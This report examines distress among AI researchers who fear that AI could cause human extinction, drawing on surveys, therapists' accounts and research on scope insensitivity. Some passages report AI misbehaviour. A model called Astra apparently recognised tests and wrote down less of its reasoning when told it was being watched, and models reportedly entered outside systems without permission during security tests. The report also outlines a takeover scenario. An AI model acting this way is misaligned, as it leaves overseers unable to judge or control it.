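# The psychological burden of working on AI that might end humanity

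## Who works on AI they fear, and what they believe

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence, test it or try to make it safe believe that it could kill everyone. They have ordinary jobs, with salaries and deadlines, in a field whose success they think might be fatal. Research on how this affects them is new and limited. This section describes what they fear, which jobs they do, and how widely others share their belief.

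Most of the fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) sets the threshold at systems that do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled researchers using a lower threshold, the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of tasks, and 22.3% thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have no say over anything important.

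Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research, done both inside and outside the labs, aims to keep them under control and harmless. The two overlap in practice, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

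The argument that AI could cause extinction starts with how labs build it. They train a system until its behaviour looks right instead of writing out its goals by hand, and nobody has a dependable way to check that it pursues what they meant. Researchers call a system misaligned if its goals differ from the ones people intended. Almost any goal gives such a system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. People can correct a system while it is weak. But if AI takes over AI research, each generation could help build a stronger one, and the chance to correct it might pass before anyone noticed. Humanity could then die because it was in the way or as a side effect, which the blogger Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, compares to an anthill under a new road. He finds an engineered pathogen and a nuclear war the most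 plausible routes. Switching the system off would not help, he argues, because a machine able to design a plague could also convince people it was curing cancer.

Many specialists find this unconvincing. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a working virus depends on sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced piece ruins the virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the more basic objection that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, and she does not think this one is. The dispute matters a great deal for policy but less for psychology, because people who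 expect a catastrophe live with that expectation whether or not it is well founded.

### Five kinds of worker

Capabilities researchers in the labs are in the most awkward position, since by their own account each success brings the system they fear nearer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Lab employees also work with new models weeks before the public gets them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a typical employee who watches fast-improving systems all day and spends the evening with like-minded friends, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. The average manager elsewhere uses AI to write better emails and wonders why it gets so much attention.

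Safety researchers in the labs can more easily explain why they work there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly lowered the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But lab employees complain that the labs celebrate the people who build new models more than the people who urge caution, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, says in the same report that it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction before she left.

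Government testers examine models that they did not build and mostly cannot stop. In the United States, intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release under a voluntary arrangement with the developers, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Testers can end up in a difficult position, whoever employs them. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the safety tests on OpenAI's model Astra. The model could tell that it was being tested about half the time, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

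Others work at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligent AI for many years, or hold short fellowships, often at the start of their careers. Field ran the 2025 survey from one of these fellowships, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, and recruited most of its safety researchers there. Fellows lack a lab's pay and its access to unreleased systems, and their fellowships soon end. They may worry more about never getting the chance to do good than about doing harm.

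A few senior scientists came to fear a field they had helped to found. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most decorated researchers in AI, both argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. In May 2023 many leading scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. For the founders who signed, the question of responsibility concerns work they have already done, which nobody can now withdraw.

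People move between these groups, and the same belief can lead them to opposite decisions. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano gave that danger as his reason for joining OpenAI in the same week that Coxon gave much the same reason for leaving Anthropic.

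### How widespread the belief is

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace that has polled authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, long before the alarms of 2026. According to SMARTmania, 1,489 people estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. A quarter of them said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes from these figures, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything.

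In the 2023 round, the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. The later median of 10% is weak evidence that concern doubled in a year. The mean barely moved, and people who guess at probabilities tend to pick round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The two groups of respondents may also not be comparable. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned several versions of the question, and one of them already produced a median of 10%. The 1,489 answers in the later round cover nearly the whole sample, which suggests that AI Impacts either changed the design or pooled the versions.

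Critics have long suspected that worried researchers are more likely to reply. About a tenth of those contacted replied in the latest round, down from 15% in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an earlier invitation because he thought the questions took the perspective of people who already expect doom. Self-selection can distort such numbers. When organisers asked the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard a similar question, the median answer before the talk was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

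AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly good reply to the objection that alarmed researchers skewed its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it offered payment to attract people with no special interest. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so very few can have quit over the extinction questions. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

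But the same finding is also a reason to be careful with the word "belief". Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents called the social impact of such machines a particular interest of theirs. Many of the rest gave human extinction a 5% chance in a questionnaire that took perhaps 15 minutes, and presumably were not troubled by their answer. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* puts the share of researchers concerned about that threat at just 3%, although a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. These results need not conflict, because a researcher can give a risk some probability when asked for a number and still worry far more about who uses today's systems and how.

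The other recent survey, by Cybernews, made news in November 2026 because more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, a quarter preferred the present pace, and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, so "stopping" here means a pause. With 103 answers, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true share who favour slowing or pausing could be below half.

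More than four in ten of the same researchers gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century a probability of at least 10%. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and the danger they named most often for the next ten years was malicious use by people, at 37.9%. Wanting to slow AI development is much more common than expecting to die from it. Opinions were similarly mixed when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a Swedish university, put the risk at 60 to 80%, others thought the evidence was very weak, and some declined to give an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

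Field's survey of 111 experts helps explain the split. Respondents divided loosely into those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. Safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for industry staff. The direction of this gap is unsurprising, but its exact size means little because the sample included only about ten safety researchers. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field interprets this as a gap in knowledge, but worry could just as easily lead people to read about the subject.

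None of these polls separates out the staff of frontier labs, the people most at issue. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had signed a letter asking for an international means of slowing development. The other evidence on lab staff is what individuals say.

### Whether the fear is marketing

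Many people doubt that AI developers who warn of catastrophe mean what they say. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it very powerful. In March 2025, an AFP report carried by The Star, *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), found that many researchers regarded lab leaders' talk of imminent AGI as spin. Others suspect that the companies want regulation that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the takeover risk is overblown, and he told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* raised the possibility of a strategic retreat in the name of safety.

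The same month, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on a site called frominside.ai. It filmed 22 interviews and has published 12. The interviewees said that their concern was sincere and had nothing to do with marketing. Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, described the labs as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers that they were right to be wary of her, because a lab pays her salary.

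The interviewees are a poor sample, as Palisade admits. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. Only one of the twelve came from Anthropic, and he had left. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon, so it was hardly a neutral interviewer. The videos therefore cannot show what proportion of lab staff are afraid or whether their fear is justified. They also do not rule out that companies use this fear commercially, since a firm can do so even when its employees are sincere.

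Their statements do refute the claim that nobody inside the companies believes AI could end humanity. Several of the speakers criticise firms that employ them or once did, which makes publicity an unlikely motive. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Coxon even claims that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private, though nobody else can check his account of those conversations.

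The history of the fear is better evidence against the theory that it is marketing than any of the interviews. Goedecke, who thinks the doom scenario is too silly to believe, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were publishing the argument by 2008, when there was no product to advertise and no share price to raise. This doesn't show that everyone who repeats the argument today is sincere, and a safety researcher's livelihood does now depend in part on the danger seeming real. Still, the marketing theory doesn't easily explain why people made the argument for well over a decade before there was anything to sell. It is more plausible as a suspicion about how companies use the fear than as an account of where the fear came from.

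Some doubters say that anyone who truly believed AI might end humanity would be doing something far more drastic than going to the office. Goedecke answers that many researchers think someone will build superintelligence regardless, and that safe AI may be humanity's best hope, so staying can look like a duty. Some evidently accept this reasoning sincerely, whether or not it holds up. Their position raises the questions of how they bear responsibility for work they think might kill everyone, whether a person can think sanely about stakes that large, and whether ignoring the subject or resigning would relieve the burden.

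## How common the distress is, and what causes it

The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey of people working on what they consider the world's most important neglected problems. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site clearerthinking.org and whose team did the survey, discussed the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good. Most respondents found the work psychologically hard, but very few appeared to have a clinical disorder such as major depression.

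### Greenberg's survey

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway through. Respondents were typically 25 to 45 years old and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg's team asked them which difficulties on a list they faced, and the median respondent picked six.

The most common complaint was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), difficulties with other people (28%), or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) thought these problems reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

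Greenberg sees no contradiction between these figures and the rarity of clinical disorders, because a person can struggle badly without meeting the criteria for one. Burnout is a particularly loose category. Psychologists usually mean exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after long strain at work, but Greenberg accepts anything from lost motivation to feeling too stressed to function, so someone who was merely sick of a project could have ticked the same box as someone who could no longer work. The guilt is easier to interpret because one respondent explained that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work seems sufficient and "'I did enough today' almost never arrives".

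Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who conducted the interview, describes about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Some of them build the community around effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The percentages are for the whole group, and people who have since quoted them as describing AI safety workers are wrong. One very weak estimate for the AI safety field comes from a commentator who assumed that the AI workers in the group would look much the same, and asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 how much output the field loses to poor mental health. The model's answer was 6 to 7%, with a range of roughly 3 to 13%, and the commentator admitted to having only skimmed the reasoning.

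Combining people who work on different causes also makes the answers most relevant to AI harder to interpret. A campaigner against factory farming may feel a lot of guilt, but has no special reason to expect the problem to kill her. If most of the people who chose fear of death worked on AI or pandemics, the rate among people in those two fields would be well above 22%.

Even a random sample of this size would leave the percentages uncertain by roughly 9 to 13 points either way, so they can't reliably show which of burnout, guilt and anxiety is most common. People also chose whether to answer, and those who find the work hard have more reason to respond to a survey about it, which would push the percentages up. Anyone who had already quit in distress was less likely to be surveyed, which would push them down. The first bias is probably larger, although nobody has measured either.

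The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Nobody gave the same list to nurses, junior lawyers or software engineers, and almost anyone with a demanding job would tick several items on a long enough list. Greenberg's figures are decent evidence that strain is common among people who do this sort of work, but no evidence that they are worse off than other professionals or that fear of catastrophe is the reason.

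### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

Rodriguez and Greenberg recorded their interview in mid-June 2026, before alarming news came out later that summer. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had got into outside computer systems without permission during security tests, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* (2026). On 22 September the Financial Times reported that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, were on sick leave with stress and receiving counselling, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS.

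These claims come from few people. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of the article, attributes the report of sick leave to unnamed sources and then mentions four other people, who blamed tight model-testing deadlines. SBS adds that the technology's rapid spread and growing abilities had lowered morale. None of the three summaries includes a reply from the institute.

AISI had roughly 100 employees that spring, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so "several" would be a few percent of the staff. Sick leave is firmer evidence than a questionnaire answer because it has consequences for both employee and employer, and losing a few experienced testers would disrupt a small institute's work. But a hundred people in any high-pressure job might well include two or three who were off with stress, so the number alone isn't evidence of anything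 unusual about AI.

The evidence on the labs comes from individual accounts. A Google DeepMind employee told the newspaper that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission, and that many people were confused and were quitting or taking sick leave for their mental health. The employee also described a sense of losing control and building something truly harmful, but gave as an example the staff protest in April over the use of AI models in classified work for the US Defense Department. SBS also reports worry among researchers about AI software in energy networks and war zones. Someone can fear how people will use AI in these ways without expecting it to cause human extinction.

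A former AISI researcher said that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially shaken by models that could find code flaws people had missed and generate viruses that do not occur in nature. Colleagues kept asking whether anything could stop this. They had seen the test results themselves, so they were reacting to more than online arguments about superintelligence.

The Financial Times also counted more than a dozen senior researchers who, over two years, left OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind after raising concerns about safety. Resigning over safety is not a symptom of illness, and the people the newspaper named had varied motives. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. In his farewell letter, he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was one, according to The New Indian Express'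 *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*.

Hieu Pham, an engineer who left OpenAI and went home to Vietnam, described the decline in his mental health as real and frightening, and as one of the harms that come with building something extremely intelligent. He had earlier posted that he finally felt the "existential threat" of AI. In the same post, as quoted by The New Indian Express, he asked "what will be left for humans to do?" once AI becomes good enough to disrupt everything, so he seems to have feared becoming useless at least as much as dying.

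According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made news the same month, told the BBC that the people still working there were frightened too. He would have known what colleagues had told him, but he had just quit in protest. He was also describing fear, which many people feel without becoming ill or working any worse.

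### What therapists describe

Therapists can describe how the distress develops but not how common it is, because they see only the people who ask for help. The host of the 80,000 Hours interview spoke beforehand to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They told her that many clients start out excited to have learned something important that few others take seriously, and to have a chance to act on it. Some then settle into a constant, low-grade state of emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to slow down. After some years the stress can turn into burnout, often in a cycle of sprinting and crashing. One of Greenberg's respondents described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

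Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, published a more specific account in 2023. He listed six patterns, each illustrated with a character. Some people conclude that because AGI will bring either doom or utopia, nothing else matters. Ivanov's example is an engineer who quits an anti-ageing company because he thinks AGI will make his work pointless either way, and who wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth. Others cannot bear not knowing when AGI will arrive or whether anyone will be able to control it. A therapist who treats that fear as irrational makes them more anxious.

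Ivanov also describes alienation, giving the example of a researcher at an AI lab who talks about his work at his aunt's birthday party and finds his family only mildly curious. Some clients neglect everything except AI safety until they burn out, and then become depressed because they can no longer work on it. Some find the talent in the field so intimidating that they hardly dare to apply for a job, and when they do, a run of rejections seems to confirm their fears. Others find the arguments for extinction risk convincing but wonder if they are overreacting, because they see eminent scientists dismiss those arguments.

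Ivanov says he sees these problems far more often in clients from AI safety than in his other clients, though he doesn't claim they are unique to the field. This is one clinician's impression, without numbers, and he offered his services as a therapist in the same piece. One reader replied that he had all six problems and no involvement in AI safety.

Only one of Ivanov's six characters has a job in AI safety. The others include an undergraduate, a graduate who took a job outside the field after every organisation he applied to rejected him, and an academic computer scientist who does not specialise in machine learning. The patterns Ivanov describes may therefore fit people who want to work on AI safety, or who merely worry about it, at least as well as people who do the work. The distinction matters because fearing a catastrophe with no way to act on it is different from spending the day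 trying to prevent it.

A coach who works with people in the field says that clients often find their friends and therapists know too little about AI to help. Clients either spend most of the conversation explaining the technical background or are immediately reassured that somebody must have it under control. The coach suspects that this resembles the experience of climate scientists, who also live with growing evidence of a danger that people around them rarely discuss. But the coach knew of no study that had examined this in AI workers, and has a professional interest in the demand for help.

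### The comparison with academia

People can have trouble switching off, feel like imposters and burn out without believing that humanity might go extinct. One critic of the usual interpretation has therefore compared Greenberg's figures with those for early-career academics, who are also ambitious, work long hours and compete for status. On this view, fear of extinction is a suspect explanation because it is more flattering than bad habits and a short contract.

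The academic figures come from five studies. The journal Nature surveyed 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and later about 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorate). One smaller study covered 302 PhD students in Australia, and another covered 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin. The fifth study is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Its anxiety figure comes from nine studies covering 15,626 PhD students in total.

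| | Greenberg's respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and rest | 68% had trouble switching off | 49% of PhD students reported a long-hours culture at their university |
| Imposter feelings | 60% chose this | 42% of the Australian PhD students had such thoughts frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% chose "anxiety or worry" | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% chose "hopelessness or depression" | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
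| Loneliness | 32% chose "loneliness or isolation" | 24% of the Berlin researchers were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

Few rows measure the same thing in both columns, though the columns look similar. A university can have a culture of long hours without its students lying awake over their work. The Australian students were counted as having imposter thoughts only if they had them often, while Greenberg's respondents only had to tick a box.

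The rows on anxiety and depression are the most misleading, because the academic percentages count people with clinically significant symptoms, while Greenberg's count people who picked a word from a list. His team also used questionnaires for the two main disorders, and very few people appeared to have either. By that measure, people who work on catastrophic risks might even be in better mental health than PhD students. The sample was a small group of volunteers who were still in their jobs, so it can't establish this, but the result is evidence against the idea that working on extinction risk is exceptionally damaging.

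Some people in the field reply that academia is the wrong comparison, because academics are distressed by low pay, a surplus of PhDs and a lack of secure posts, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety workers are as distressed as academics without having these problems, something else must be distressing them, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

This argument depends on jobs in AI safety being secure, and many are not. A 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time positions at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, which probably leaves out many people elsewhere. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them part-time or only a few months long. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the number of people in post and the second is the number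 of places over a year, but they suggest that temporary work is a substantial part of the field.

Among 647 former fellows of nine programmes, 21.5% had held another such fellowship at some point, and 11.1% took another one afterwards. Entry has also become harder. MATS, a well-known research fellowship, accepted around 15% of its applicants in 2024 and between 4 and 7% more recently.

MATS followed up one cohort of 18 people five months after their extended fellowship ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs. This cohort is too small to generalise from, and about 80% of all MATS alumni remain in AI safety. But remaining in the field can mean moving from one grant to the next, whereas postdocs tend to have contracts that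 last for years.

The comparison with academia, then, fits fellows and independent researchers fairly well. They have reason to worry about their career prospects, whatever they believe about the risk to humanity. Job insecurity is a much weaker explanation for distress among permanent staff at frontier labs, who earn high salaries and whom rival companies are eager to hire.

### Stress inside the labs

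Lab staff also have troubles unrelated to extinction. Felix Hill's essay *200Bn Weights of Responsibility* (2024), written while he worked at DeepMind, describes what makes AI research stressful without listing extinction as a cause. He begins with how hard it was to get away from AI. At a friend's birthday party, people he barely knew queued up to ask him about it when it was the one thing he was trying not to think about. When he watched football at home, the adverts were about AI. More than two thirds of Greenberg's respondents had trouble switching off, and Hill's account shows how this can happen to someone without guilt about saving the world.

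Competition was another cause. A few large companies were trying to build the best language model, and Hill thought this was stressful for everyone involved. He compared it, with some embarrassment, to taking part in a war. A small change in a model's performance could move a company's share price by billions of dollars, and scientists' training had not prepared them for that. Many researchers also became rich suddenly. Hill thought this could cause intense anxiety too, especially in people who had chosen research because they loved it and now loved it less.

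The science had changed too. Making models bigger worked so well that it seemed to leave little room for new ideas, and even the largest companies could not afford to keep retraining their biggest models to test such ideas. Publishing had always been central to a researcher's career, but now even a minor trick that improved a model was a commercial secret. Researchers often had no idea what would become of their work, which caused Hill "immense stress". Because people changed employers so often, a close team could break up overnight and a trusted colleague could leave for a rival.

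Hill was one researcher writing in October 2024, and he doesn't estimate how much each of these things contributes. But his list shows that a lab can be a hard place to work even for someone who never thinks about the end of the world. So when a lab employee who fears extinction becomes exhausted, the fear may not be the cause.

### How belief in the stakes makes ordinary problems worse

The two explanations overlap, because believing that everything is at stake can produce the same habits that wear people out in other professions. Kommersant cites a former AISI employee who told the Financial Times that people convinced they are working on the world's most important problem can end up with a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and style of management. A manager who thinks humanity is in danger can use that to justify asking for weekend work, and an employee who agrees about the danger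 will find it harder to refuse.

Status can have a similar effect. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that in a community that admires people for doing the most good, some may start competing over who can work hardest. His interviewer said that she had always explained her wish to work more by the good it would do, but that part of her simply wanted people to admire her for it. Academics and lawyers compete in this way too, but in this field it is easy to mistake the competition for a moral duty.

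On present evidence, overwork and insecurity probably account for much of the everyday strain, and belief in catastrophe makes both harder to resist. Dread of extinction appears to be a less common complaint, though it may be a serious one for those who have it. Researchers could test this by giving the same questionnaire to lab employees who expect a catastrophe and to colleagues in the same jobs who do not. If the first group were more distressed, the job could not be the whole explanation. But anxious people may be quicker to believe in a catastrophe, so the researchers would have to follow both groups for some years to find out whether the distress or the belief came first.

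## Why stakes this large are hard to feel in proportion

Two people who both see a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone can react in opposite ways. One may feel almost nothing, while the other is too distressed to sit through a film. Psychologists have studied the first reaction in experiments on charity and conservation, though the best-known experiments did not involve people who work on AI. Accounts of the second reaction come mostly from therapists and people who have experienced it.

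### Feeling almost nothing

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for people's concern to stay much the same when a problem becomes many times larger. The standard example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), which surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. The shoppers read that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil, and wrote down the most they would pay for new rules that could force the owners to cover the ponds. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. After the researchers set aside 350 unusable or extreme answers, the average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

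Exxon commissioned the study after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected officials to use surveys of this kind to work out what it owed, so it stood to gain from evidence that such surveys were unreliable. However, one of the researchers later wrote that Exxon had no influence on their topics or methods.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Richard Carson (1997), who defends such surveys, identifies a flaw in the design. The questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a shopper who thought in percentages would have seen three small problems of similar size. Other researchers later had 87 people think aloud as they answered the same questionnaire. When Carson dropped the two highest offers from that study, the average offer rose with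 the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88. He also lists more than 30 other tests of whether people will pay more for more of the same thing.

People do respond to the size of a problem, but not in proportion to it. Even in the results Carson prefers, increasing the number of birds a hundredfold raised the average offer by less than two thirds. In another study he reanalysed, people offered about $29 to protect one American wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, although the single area made up only about a tenth of the land.

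Money is also an awkward measure of concern. A reader of *Scope insensitivity*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that someone willing to pay $100 to save ten swans would have to pay $1 million to save 100,000 at the same rate. Few people have that much money, so the bird survey can't show whether people's concern stopped growing or they reached the limit of what they could afford.

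Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, thinks people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. He calls this psychic numbing, and in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) he used it to explain why genocides such as the one in Darfur provoke so little response. In his view, sympathy depends on attention and mental images. People can picture one child but not a million, so each further death adds less feeling than the one before, and total feeling may even fall as the deaths increase.

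Slovic had tested part of this idea with two colleagues in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and a short description of a little girl, while others had statistics about starvation in Africa. People who read about the girl gave an average of $2.83, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

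Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Their average donation fell to $1.36 for the girl and was $1.26 for the statistics. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. If this result were reliable, it would be bad news for a researcher who hopes to care more about eight billion people by thinking harder about the number.

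The experiment may not be reliable. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Maier, Wong and Feldman in 2024, and classes it as a failure. In the original experiment, whether people saw the girl or the statistics accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in donations. In the replication it accounted for none, with a likely upper limit of 0.3%. Even in the original, people who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who saw the statistics. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for psychic numbing, but the bird survey and Carson's figures do not depend on it.

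Only one well-known set of experiments asked about extinction directly. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned about 2,500 members of the public and students in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit had used a similar example to argue that the second difference is far greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent every future generation. Only about a quarter of participants given the plain version of the question agreed.

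The majority's answer makes sense if only living people count, because the first step kills 80% of them and the second kills 20%. It need not be a sign of numbness. Nearly half of participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and roughly three quarters did when survival would lead to a very good future. The majority seem to have been thinking about the immediate deaths and not about what would come afterwards. A safety researcher who has read Parfit may think about the future much more, so her friends can find extinction terrible without sharing her sense that it is uniquely bad.

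Small and colleagues also describe an explanation based on proportions, in which ten deaths cause great concern in a community of 200 but much less in a country of many millions. By this reasoning, extinction should move people more than any other disaster because it kills 100% of them. But a researcher's daily work might lower the risk only very slightly, and people find it hard to care about a tiny fraction of a huge problem.

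Commitment may protect people from numbness. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that sympathy faded only among people who were not environmentalists. If the same is true of AI, people who have built a career around the danger would be less likely than the public to feel numb, and perhaps more likely to feel overwhelmed.

### Permanent alarm

Hypervigilance is a lasting state of alarm in which a person keeps scanning for danger. It begins as a normal reaction to a threat. Stress hormones raise her heart rate, her attention narrows to the danger, and her body puts off slower processes such as digestion. Greenberg described it to 80,000 Hours as a state that prepares a person for drastic action. In a house fire, this helps her get out, and then the danger ends and her body recovers.

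A researcher who fears AI has no such exit. Nothing she does on a given day removes the danger, and no one will tell her that it has passed. She may start following every development, because watching a threat approach can feel safer than looking away. Each new model or forecast then renews her alarm before it has worn off. She sleeps and rests badly, and because she is frightened, she works harder to make up for it. After months or years, she can no longer keep going. If she recovers, the danger is still there, so the alarm can start again. This would explain the cycle of sprinting and crashing that therapists see.

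People often become less afraid of something when they meet it repeatedly, but this fear lasts. Greenberg explains why with the example of a friend who flies regularly despite being terrified of it. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns from each safe flight only that flying is safe when he keeps watch. The comparison is imperfect, since flying is safe and the researcher has reasons to think that AI isn't. But she can make the same mistake and come to feel that things would go wrong if she stopped watching.

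Greenberg says even someone who cared only about results should avoid this state. An Olympic athlete who wants only to win still takes days off, because training at the limit every day leads to injury. But athletes know the date of the race, while someone who expects AGI in two or three years may think she is already in the final sprint.

This is a general account of how anxiety works, and Greenberg gives no figures for how many people in AI go through every stage.

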